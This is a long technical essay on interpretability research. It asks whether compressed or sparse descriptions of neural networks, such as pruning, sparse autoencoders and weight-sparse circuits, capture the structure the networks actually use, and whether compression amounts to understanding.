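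Comparing weights by position underestimates what independently trained networks share, because their neurons have no common order. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, reordered one network's neurons to match another's. The reordering that aligned the two full networks also aligned their pruned versions at each stage of pruning. Averaging the two networks' weights after the reordering reduced accuracy much less than averaging them without it. This is good evidence for corresponding structure in the weights, but the correspondence already existed before pruning.

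Matching neurons also helps a ticket work in a network with a different random start. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, transferred patterns that kept a tenth of a network's weights. On small photographs from ten classes, the original ticket reached 91.2% accuracy. The same pattern in a network with a different start reached 88.7% without matching and 89.4% with it, so matching recovered over a quarter of the gap. It worked better in wider networks, where neurons are easier to match. Sharma and colleagues report that a matched pattern can reach the full network's accuracy in some cases. So the patterns contain some information that isn't specific to one random start, though usually less than the original ticket does.

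### Are networks more alike after compression?

Many people infer that compression removes what is peculiar to each network and keeps what networks share. If so, two independently trained networks should be more similar after compression than before, which researchers could test directly.

In a simple model, each network's activations are the sum of a part that both networks share, a part specific to that network, and noise from compression, all uncorrelated with one another. The correlation between corresponding activations in the two networks is then the shared variance divided by the total variance.

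| Effect of compression | Shared | Peculiar | Noise | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Halves the peculiar part | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Halves both parts | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Adds noise | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

Compression makes networks more similar only if it removes more of what is unique to each network than of what they share. If rounding mostly adds unrelated noise, as the results for single features suggest, it should make networks slightly less similar.

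Sirikova and Chan (2026) ran the closest existing test in *The Triangle of Similarity*. They pruned pairs of vision models step by step and tracked the similarity between them, measured by CKA. For pairs such as ResNet18 and ResNet50, they report that similarity often stayed stable or rose slightly with moderate pruning, then declined. For ResNet18 and a small vision transformer, it often fell at first and sometimes rose again under extreme pruning. They suggest that moderate pruning removes weights specific to each training run and exposes a shared core.

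This result is tentative. Sirikova and Chan describe these patterns in words and don't give numbers for the size of the rise. Even ResNet18 and ResNet50 differ in depth and width. They also found that accuracy often fell much faster than a model's similarity to its own unpruned version, so a rise under extreme pruning could come from networks that barely work. If two badly damaged networks both responded only to the brightness of an image, their CKA score would be 1.

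Grosse and Backes compared networks with the same architecture and different random starts, and found that pruning did not make the networks' outputs more similar. Similarity stayed about the same under moderate pruning and fell under heavier pruning, roughly as accuracy did. However, the lightest pruning they tested removed half the weights, they retrained the networks after each round, and they compared outputs instead of internal features.

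There is also evidence that pruned networks keep traits that distinguish them from other networks. *Lost in Pruning* (2021) found that a pruned image classifier behaved more like its unpruned parent than a separately trained network did. Pruning could still make separately trained networks slightly more alike, even if each stays closest to its parent.

No published study seems to have made the full comparison. Researchers could take perhaps ten networks with the same architecture but different random starts and data orders, and measure the similarity of all 45 pairs using the calibrated neighbour score and matched features. They would then compress each network separately and measure again. They should use rounding and pruning without retraining, because retraining on the same data could itself make the networks more alike. They should also stop before the loss has risen much, because damaged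 networks could look similar only because they fail in the same way.

Two controls would help to interpret a rise in similarity between compressed networks. One is to add random noise to the original weights until the loss rises as much as it does under compression, which would show how ordinary damage affects similarity. The other is to compare each compressed network with its own parent, which would show how much it had changed. The popular inference that compression reveals shared structure would gain support if similarity between networks rose under compression but not under random noise, and if this held for several compression methods.

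## Whether the compact structure found is the structure the network uses

A short, readable description of a network's activity doesn't prove that its parts are the network's concepts, although researchers often conclude this. If one feature fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, it doesn't follow that the network has a concept of the bridge and uses it. Other descriptions may be just as short but have different parts, the network may not rely on the parts that stand out, and an equally readable description may fit a network that has learned nothing.

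### Describing activations in fewer bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a compressor of activations. The sender transmits the dictionary once. For each token, she then lists which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver adds those features up to rebuild the activation approximately. If L₀ of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, a token costs at most about

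L₀ · (B + log₂ D)

bits, because picking out one feature takes log₂ D bits. A public SAE for GPT-2 has about 65 active features out of 25,000. At 7 bits per strength, that makes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending the layer's 768 activations directly. The dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers, so at 8 bits each the savings pay for it after about 39,000 tokens. The comparison slightly flatters the SAE, whose reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance.

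SAE designers usually try to keep the number of active features low. A dictionary with an entry for every possible 128-token text would need only one active feature at a time, but it would explain nothing. Description length penalises such a dictionary, because naming one entry takes about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues' paper gives 13,993, apparently because they multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them.) They therefore propose choosing the SAE with the shortest description at a given accuracy. For images of handwritten digits, that SAE's features looked like pen strokes. SAEs with more features but fewer active at a time had memorised whole digits, and SAEs with fewer features used small fragments.

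The same criterion can determine whether a combination should have its own feature. Suppose dogs and leashes each appear in 10% of texts, independently. A separate feature for "dog and leash" lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, but it raises the average number of bits needed to state which features are active from 0.938 to 0.954 per text. If the two instead appear together in 9% of texts, the extra feature lowers that number from 0.938 to 0.598.

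This is a sensible way to choose among explanations, but Ayonrinde and colleagues don't guarantee that the chosen features are the true factors behind the activations. The criterion favors features that fit the statistics of the activations well, regardless of how later layers use those activations.

### Many dictionaries for the same activations

If the best description were unique, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted two features as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows their directions to differ by up to about 45 degrees. Two SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 32,000 features, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries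 of 131,000.

Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched features were easy to describe, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single SAE therefore misses some features that are easy to describe, and a clear description doesn't show that a feature belongs to a unique set. Agreement between SAEs rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. It was higher for SAEs with an older kind of sparsity penalty, so the low agreement depends partly on the method.

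Defenders of SAEs can reply that the features that fail to recur are mostly unimportant. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, and features tended to recur either nearly always or almost never. This agreement was higher than Paulo and Belrose found, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser. Deleting recurring features damaged the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features fired less than half as often, but there were enough of them that they fired more in total. Descriptions of the unstable features were also more often about fragments of words.

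Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same space. If a network represented the days of the week as points on a circle, two SAEs could cover the circle's plane with different directions, and both would have found the right plane. The evidence for this is weaker than the deletion test, because the unstable features' directions had an effective rank of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and any two spaces that large overlap a great deal. But a classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE recognised them about as well in another, which suggests that they occupy a particular region.

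Two descriptions can also be equally accurate and equally sparse but preserve different information, depending partly on what they were trained to preserve. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that such pairs exist using activations with two components. Each of two reconstructions gets a different component right and distorts the other by the same amount. In GPT-2, adding a term to the SAE's training that protects linearly readable information reduced the distortion of that information by about 11%, at almost the same reconstruction error. About two thirds of randomly chosen readouts clearly improved, but when the model ran on these reconstructions, it did worse at naming the person to whom John hands a drink.

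A sparse description may not require an SAE. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward blocks are as sparse a set of features as an SAE provides.

### Large signals and important signals

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether a feature is linearly readable from whether the network uses it in later computation. Showing that the network uses it requires an intervention.

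The size of a signal is a poor substitute for that test. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input. One answer followed a simple linear rule and the other a complicated nonlinear one. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs and read both answers from its last hidden layer in the same way. Yet the linear answer accounted for over 50% of that layer's variance and the nonlinear one for only about 5%.

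The share of variance that a compression keeps can be misleading. Suppose a layer places every input at (±3, ±1), where the first sign gives the easy answer and the second the hard one, and the output uses each sign equally well. The first direction has 90% of the variance, so compressing the layer to one dimension keeps that direction and loses only 10% of the variance. But the network can then only guess the hard answer. Li and colleagues found the converse in OLMo-2 7B, which could do without its highest-variance directions.

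*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that SAEs have the same bias because their training penalises squared error. In the network that answers two questions, a reconstruction could capture 95% of the variance and still leave out nearly everything about the answer to the hard one.

Part of the bias arises because networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first end up with more variance. When researchers trained a network on the hard question first, the gap narrowed. The bias also arises because a nonlinear feature can have several incompatible representations. For example, one network might compute "exactly one of A and B is true" with one neuron for "A but not B" and a second neuron for "B but not A". Another network might have neurons for "at least one" and "both", and subtract the second value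 from the first. The first network's neurons have the same values for "neither" as for "both", and the other network's have the same values for "only A" as for "only B". No map, linear or nonlinear, can therefore turn either representation into the other, although both networks follow the rule exactly.

This affects similarity scores too. Lampinen and colleagues report cases where networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. They suggest that much of the observed convergence between networks could be agreement on the easiest features. They also consider a more hopeful explanation, that limits on what is efficient to compute or learn push networks towards similar representations.

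In principle, a system could compute without any readable features. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the intermediate results look like noise even though the calculation is orderly. This encryption is usually too slow for practical use, which gives some reason to expect trained networks to represent information in a more readable form.

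A readable description can also get the steps wrong. Researchers use cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs, to trace how features affect one another across layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a logic problem with a known solution and found that they could replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. If a language model went from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, a transcoder might show a direct link from city to capital. The transcoder's outputs would be right, but its explanation would leave out the state.

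### Networks that have learned nothing

If SAE features reveal what a network has learned, an SAE trained on a network with random weights should find much less. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs on trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used that description to judge which marked words in new passages had activated the feature. The scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions of the largest model. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower.

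Random networks score well because their inputs already have structure. A network with random weights still gives each token its own fixed vector, and later layers preserve some of the differences between tokens. An SAE can then find a feature that is correctly described as firing on the word "dog". When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell to near chance.

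Another measurement did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. Readable features may therefore reflect learning, but a high average readability score doesn't show that they do.

A different control keeps the trained network but restricts what the SAE can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which Shi and colleagues cited, tested SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values, mainly using the language model Gemma-2-2B. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on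 changing one fact without changing others.

"Barely moved" slightly overstates the limit, because the loosest restriction let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. At that angle, 36% of a direction's squared length lies outside its starting direction, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. The scores give more reason to doubt the tests than to doubt that the network has features.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations whose true features they knew. The activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, with about 20 features active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations reasonably well using the wrong features.

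### Two networks that draw the same skull

The distilled students never quite matched their teachers' behaviour, so their results don't show whether ordinary training can produce networks with identical behaviour but very different internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this.

Their first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of 15. The site then mutated the small networks that drew those favourites to produce the next generation. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every pixel it can receive. One line of breeding led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into standard layers, then used gradient descent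 to train a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

Because the inputs are pixels, we can also draw each hidden neuron's activations as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the network has only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the left and right halves match only in the final output.

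Changing single weights confirms the difference between the two networks. In the evolved network, one weight controls the height of the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and usually breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation because the network splits one regularity into disconnected pieces and mixes things that should vary separately. They call the evolved network's organisation a unified factored representation.

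The skull's two halves nearly mirror each other in both networks' outputs, so a short description of either image would mention the symmetry. But only the evolved network uses that symmetry to produce the image. A regularity that shortens the description of a network's behaviour therefore need not be part of its mechanism.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network might be orderly along combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They checked the main directions of its activations and changed its weights along random directions, and still found disorder. They also found it in networks with a more standard type of neuron.

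The small scale is a more serious limitation. These are tiny networks, each drawing one picture, and the paper analyses only two other pictures in similar depth. Every pixel was also a training example, so the trained network had no unseen cases where a general rule would have helped. The evolved network had unusual help, since people had selected its ancestors over many generations and it could use neurons whose response is symmetric by design. The evidence from language models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but got 10 when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. It may have used separate counting mechanisms, but a wrong answer alone can't establish that. The skull example shows that a network can produce the right output from a disordered internal structure, but it doesn't show how common this is in large models.

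A follow-up suggests that gradient descent doesn't have to produce this disorder. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network alongside a second that learned to reconstruct its activations, and rewarded the first for making them easy to reconstruct. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular neurons than one trained normally, and its output was nearly the same.

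Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on grokking, using division modulo 97. The median network began to generalise after about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the best speedup was more than a hundredfold. These figures count only the main network's steps, though the second network also needs training. This is good evidence that pressure to compress activations can help a network find a general rule, and it suggests that ordinary training applies less of this pressure than it could.

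### Transformers that separate independent factors

Ordinary training can also produce tidy structure. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, the five outputs combined into one of 432 tokens. The tokens had no internal parts, so a network could learn about the processes only from patterns in the sequences.

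To predict the next token, a network must track what past tokens reveal about each process's hidden state. Each state has three dimensions, but probabilities must add up to 1, so two numbers per process are enough. Tracking the five processes separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. Each process had its own subspace, at right angles to the others. Networks 480 dimensions wide, more than enough for the joint representation, gave similar results, so training must favour the compact solution for some reason other than lack of room.

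Shai and colleagues then made the processes depend on one another, so that tracking them separately reduced accuracy. The networks still learned the separate representation first and added dimensions later. This is some of the best evidence that training favours compact, meaningful parts even when they temporarily make the network less accurate.

The result depends on data built from clean factors, which ordinary text may not have. Finding each factor in its own subspace of the activations also doesn't by itself prove that later layers use it. But the researchers had calculated the expected geometry in advance, so they didn't impose the factors on the network or read them into it afterwards. The result may differ from the skull example because a sequence predictor repeatedly receives new combinations of the same factors, while the skull network had only one fixed picture to reproduce.

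### Circuits small enough to read

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took a more direct approach by forcing networks to be sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

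One task is to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal, which determines the closing mark. Across the tasks, deleting the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance.

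In another task, the model had to decide whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages an open-bracket signal over the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 80 tokens they give 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 from one open bracket in 20 tokens. A model that uses this circuit should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A merely plausible story about the circuit would probably not have led to that prediction.

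However, the sparse models are readable partly because their training forced them to be, so they don't show that ordinary networks contain equally small circuits. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. In an early attempt to extend this work to dense models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

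The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's computations. This can happen because the search looks for any small set of nodes that does the task while every other node is frozen at its average. The set it finds may work differently when the rest of the network is active. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes this way is an imperfect test. The bracket circuit has better support than most because a prediction based on it held for the complete model.

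### Testing a reading

Researchers should intervene on a feature before claiming that a network uses it, but interventions test only the features they have already found. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that contribute to the same behaviour, making one mechanism look like the only one. Researchers should therefore try interventions of different strengths and check how much of the behaviour remains unexplained.

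Researchers also need to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, and again with random feature directions, for the same reason that similarity scores need a comparison with shuffled inputs. If the random versions do as well, the result provides little evidence about what the network learned.

Retraining the SAE on one network with different seeds shows whether a feature depends on the SAE's random initialization, which Gerasimov and colleagues tested. Showing that different networks share the feature requires retraining the network as well. If individual features don't recur, researchers should compare the subspaces those features span before concluding that nothing recurs.

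Finally, a description has to work on inputs that were not used to write it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, show how much this matters. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those tokens. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A weight passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%. The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed.

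| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample of text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

About one in eight weights in Pythia-70M seemed to have a clear role on the original text, but only one in 250 reliably did across the ten new samples. Some of that drop may be noise, because single weights in a dense network have small effects and their scores vary from sample to sample. But more than half of the Pythia weights that had seemed to have a clear role no longer did on the first new sample, while nearly all of those in the sparse code model still did.

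## Whether compact structure amounts to understanding

A compact description of a network bears on whether a person who has the description understands the network. It also bears on the separate question of whether the network itself understands its subject, such as arithmetic or planetary motion.

How well a person understands a network depends on what its description lets them work out. Someone who knows that Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit takes an average can predict that the network will fail on long nested lists. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) uses an example from logic to show that a short description isn't enough. The single connective "not both", written ↑, can replace every other connective, including "and", "or" and "not", but "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). This makes the vocabulary as small as possible but ordinary reasoning much harder.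 A compressed file of weights is also short, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it.

Whether the network itself understands anything is harder to judge. Philosophers usually distinguish understanding from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone can know it is raining while knowing very little about why, whereas the things people understand seem more structured and interconnected. Several accounts of understanding explain that structure in terms of compression.

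### Patterns, proofs and planets

Dennett (1991) proposed in *Real Patterns* that a pattern really exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list. For example, a picture of black vertical bars on white, each ten dots wide, might have 900 dots and some random noise. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If noise flips 1% of the dots, an ideal code needs about 73 bits to identify them, plus a short statement of the rule for the bars. At 25% it needs about 730 bits, which is still shorter than the full list. At 50% the noise erases the bars, and the code needs all 900 bits.

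The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Suppose one person bets on the next dot using the simple bars and accepts many errors, while another uses a complicated rule that also predicts some of the noise. Both can make money, and Dennett argues that there may be no deeper fact about which pattern is right.

Dennett asked whether beliefs are real, and in his account it is the observer who does the compressing. We can predict that someone will duck when we throw a brick at them, without tracing every nerve signal, because we attribute beliefs to them. The brain need not contain a separate structure for each belief. This view would let us attribute understanding to a neural network whenever doing so predicts its behaviour compactly, even if its internals were as disordered as those of the network trained to draw a skull.

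Wilkenfeld (2019) instead argues in *Understanding as Compression* that the compression is in the person who understands. On this account, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised a long proof for an exam and would have been lost after forgetting a single step, whereas a logician can rebuild the proof from its main idea and the rules of the system.

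Not all compression adds understanding. A quick rule for a run of similar symbols in the proof would leave the student less to memorise without explaining anything. Wilkenfeld answers that the account concerns people, who would rarely find such a rule useful. This answer works less well for networks, which can easily store regularities that no person would use, so it doesn't exclude shallow compression in them.

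Queloz and Beckmann define understanding in a way that can apply to machines. A cognitive system understands a domain if it has a model of the domain's structure that helps it predict and compress data from that domain. Kepler, for example, condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. Anyone who has those laws and a few observations of Venus can calculate its later positions instead of storing them. On this view, compression is a consequence, or "shadow", of understanding and not the same thing.

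Queloz and Beckmann also explain why human understanding tends to be simple. People have to remember their models, show others that they have them, and teach them. In the notation of the two-part code, people minimise

L(D | M) + λ · L(M)

where M is the model, D is the data and λ is the weight on simplicity. Suppose a simple model takes 100 bits and leaves 1,000 bits of data to encode, while a complicated one takes 600 bits and leaves 450. At λ = 1 the complicated model wins, by 1,050 to 1,100. At λ = 2 the simple one wins, by 1,200 to 1,650. A network trained only for accurate prediction has no need to explain itself to anyone, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to reach "opaque understanding", which combines accurate predictions with a model too complicated to communicate. A network could then understand its subject although nobody understood the network.

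### The zip program

A zip program can shrink an astronomy textbook without understanding anything about planets, which suggests that compression doesn't require understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that even a zip program exploits real structure, since it finds repeated strings and common symbols. It can therefore crudely predict what comes next, which is how Delétang and colleagues could use gzip to generate data. A stenographer who rewrote Brahe's catalogue in shorthand would also exploit real structure, but it would be the structure of Brahe's notation. All compression therefore reflects sensitivity to some structure, but compression alone doesn't show which structure it is.

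This reply answers the objection to Queloz and Beckmann's own theory, because they don't equate understanding with compression. The objection still holds against anyone who does, such as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, whose slogan "comprehension is compression" they quote.

The concession is too weak, because the amount of compression doesn't even rank the stenographer and Kepler correctly. Suppose the catalogue has 10,000 entries. Shorthand that saves 12 characters per entry saves 120,000 characters. Laws that predict most of the digits in each position might save five characters per entry, or 50,000 in total, minus the space needed to state the laws. The stenographer would have the shorter book but still couldn't predict where Venus will be next month. The definition therefore depends mainly on its requirement of a model of the right domain, and file size can't show whether a system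 meets that requirement.

The definition also seems to imply that a zip program understands how strings repeat, unless the program doesn't count as a cognitive system. Queloz and Beckmann can answer that understanding comes in degrees and that the zip program has a very low degree of it. That answer is consistent, but it stretches the word "understanding" well beyond its ordinary use.

### A table of every answer

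A giant lookup table has the opposite problem, because it answers well without compressing anything. The complete table of addition modulo 113 is far longer than the one-line program that prints it. On Wilkenfeld's account, the table understands nothing, much like the student with the memorised proof, and this is the conclusion most people would want. But the table gives the right answer to every question about addition modulo 113, so anyone who wants to deny that it understands has to consider how it produces its answers.

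Such tables are impossible outside small domains. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, far too many for any physical table to store. A network that answers a wide range of new questions well must therefore use regularities of some kind, though they may be shallow.

Conklin is more hopeful in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*. Language models learn from tens of terabytes of text but take up only gigabytes, so they must permanently discard detail, which makes the compression "lossy". Conklin argues that this forces them to abstract. Unlike a lookup table, which keeps every quirk of the data, a lossy compressor puts things that play similar roles close together, so it can handle cases that weren't in the data.

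However, a system can discard detail without forming abstractions. A lookup table that loses every second entry is lossy too. The JPEG format, one of Conklin's own examples, drops fine variations in colour without representing any of the objects in a photograph. Abstraction depends on which details a system discards, and a network may well store rules for some topics and lists for others.

Storing answers isn't evidence against understanding either. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table by heart but can also work out products by repeated addition. A network that stored both the table and the rule would need more bits than one that stored only the rule, but it would understand multiplication at least as well.

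### A compact falsehood

Suppose every available source gives the sum of a and b modulo 113 as one more than it really is. A Python program that prints this false table needs only two more characters than one that prints the true table, so it takes 488 bits instead of 472. An excellent compressor of the sources would find the false rule and get every sum wrong.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested a milder version of this case by training transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all possible wrong solutions. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

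In a model with 86 million weights, the correct solution's share was 59% when the errors were random, but 49% when they all followed one false rule. In ordinary text, too, the models showed no preference for the true versions when half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs had the same substitutions throughout, such as Japan for every mention of France. When false solutions made up 60% of the mathematics data and all followed one rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs.

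The preference for truth over random errors is smaller than a common measure suggests. That measure compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, and the same model chose correctly 87% of the time on it. But if errors can take 12 forms, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives each form a probability of about 4%, so it would rate the correct solution well above any single wrong one even with no preference for truth. By the stricter measure, smaller models showed no preference on the main dataset.

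Despite its title, the paper doesn't show that compression causes these effects, and Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that it did. If models rejected errors because errors take more bits to describe, they should have rejected a false rule more strongly when it had more constants to memorise. Instead, the correct solution's share fell from 55.6% for a rule with one constant to 51.3% for a rule with 64. The 55.6% result is also an exception to the main finding, because the models slightly preferred the truth to a consistent false rule. In further tests with models of up to 3 billion weights, the correct solution did worse when the model could learn to predict which error would appear. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

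Under both philosophical accounts, a compact but false representation can fail to count as understanding of the real subject. Wilkenfeld requires the representation to be accurate, though the paper allows for dropping this requirement. Queloz and Beckmann require a model of the domain's own structure. But a system that has only the testimony can't check either requirement by counting bits.

Defenders can answer that false rules make data harder to compress as the data become more varied. Queloz and Beckmann point out that Newton's laws do better than Kepler's once the data include comets and tides as well as planets. Similarly, receipts and measurements would contradict a false rule for addition, and the compressor would need extra bits to encode the exceptions. This answer works well for arithmetic, which appears in all kinds of data. It is weaker for a subject known from only a few sources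 that repeat one another. If all text consistently swapped France and Japan, nothing in the text would contradict the swap.

### Compression and test scores

Language models that compress text better also score higher on tests. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* compared 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and mathematics. In each field, models that needed fewer bits per character to encode recent text from that field had higher average scores, with a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and average score. The paper defined intelligence as this average score.

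A year later, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) challenged the linear relationship for code. The earlier coding tests mainly involved completing Python programs, and several newer models showed no clear relationship on them. Xuyang and colleagues therefore added other programming languages and tasks such as explaining and repairing code. They also trained each model briefly on the expected answer format, because a model can fail a test through formatting alone. StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers on a coding benchmark before this training and one afterwards.

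They found that bits per character had a nearly linear relationship with the logarithm of the score, with a correlation of −0.956. Each equal saving in bits therefore multiplies the score by about the same factor. If one saving raises a score from 20 to 30, the next equal saving raises it to 45. Over a short range such a curve looks straight, which may explain the earlier result. The finding challenges the shape of the relationship, but the link between compression and scores remains strong.

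The link is weaker for compression inside the network. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) studied the activations of 47 open models. It estimated how much information the activations held about the next token and divided that by how much they held about the current one. A ratio near 1 means that the network keeps little information that doesn't help prediction. The models' average score on six benchmarks had a correlation of 0.52 with this ratio and 0.76 with how well the activations separated answers people preferred from answers they rejected. The ratio did not predict how well models followed instructions. So the kind of information a network keeps seems to matter at least as much as how efficiently it keeps it.

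None of these correlations can settle what a network understands. Larger models with better training would improve at both compression and tests whether they had learned about the world or only subtler habits of writing. Bits per character is also an average over a lot of text, so a serious misunderstanding may hardly affect it. If a model confuses cause and effect in one sentence in a thousand, and each error adds five bits, the average rises by only 0.00005 bits per character, assuming 100 characters per sentence. Benchmarks can catch some of these errors, but they depend on an answer key. If the key repeated a consistent falsehood from the training text, a model that had learned the falsehood would be marked correct.

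### Text and the world it describes

Sutskever expects a good predictor of text to learn about the reality that produced it. But Conklin notes that people write down only part of what they know, and that the internet is a biased sample of what they write. A model can also predict text using structure at several depths. Word counts show which words tend to follow others, grammar also applies to sentences nobody has written before, and knowledge of the subject helps predict what a truthful author will say. Queloz and Beckmann rightly add that grasping a language's grammar is an achievement in itself, even though it isn't knowledge of a subject such as planets.

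To distinguish knowledge of the text from knowledge of the world, researchers need cases where the two lead to different answers. One way is to change the notation but keep the facts, for example by explaining an unfamiliar coordinate system to a model and then asking where Venus will be. The stenographer's shorthand would not help with this question, but Kepler's laws would still work because the planet's motion has not changed.

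Another way is to keep the familiar wording but change the facts. Suppose an invented planet takes 100 days to orbit its star, and a second planet is four times as far from the star. By Kepler's third law, the second takes 4^1.5 = 8 times as long, or 800 days. A model that can recite the law but can't apply it to invented planets has learned little beyond the wording. Queloz and Beckmann list such hypothetical questions, along with unusually hard cases, among the signs of understanding.

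They also list errors that follow a pattern, but this is a weaker sign. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit uses a crude method, and its errors follow a pattern too. Such a pattern shows that the network has a definite method, but that method may still match the subject poorly.

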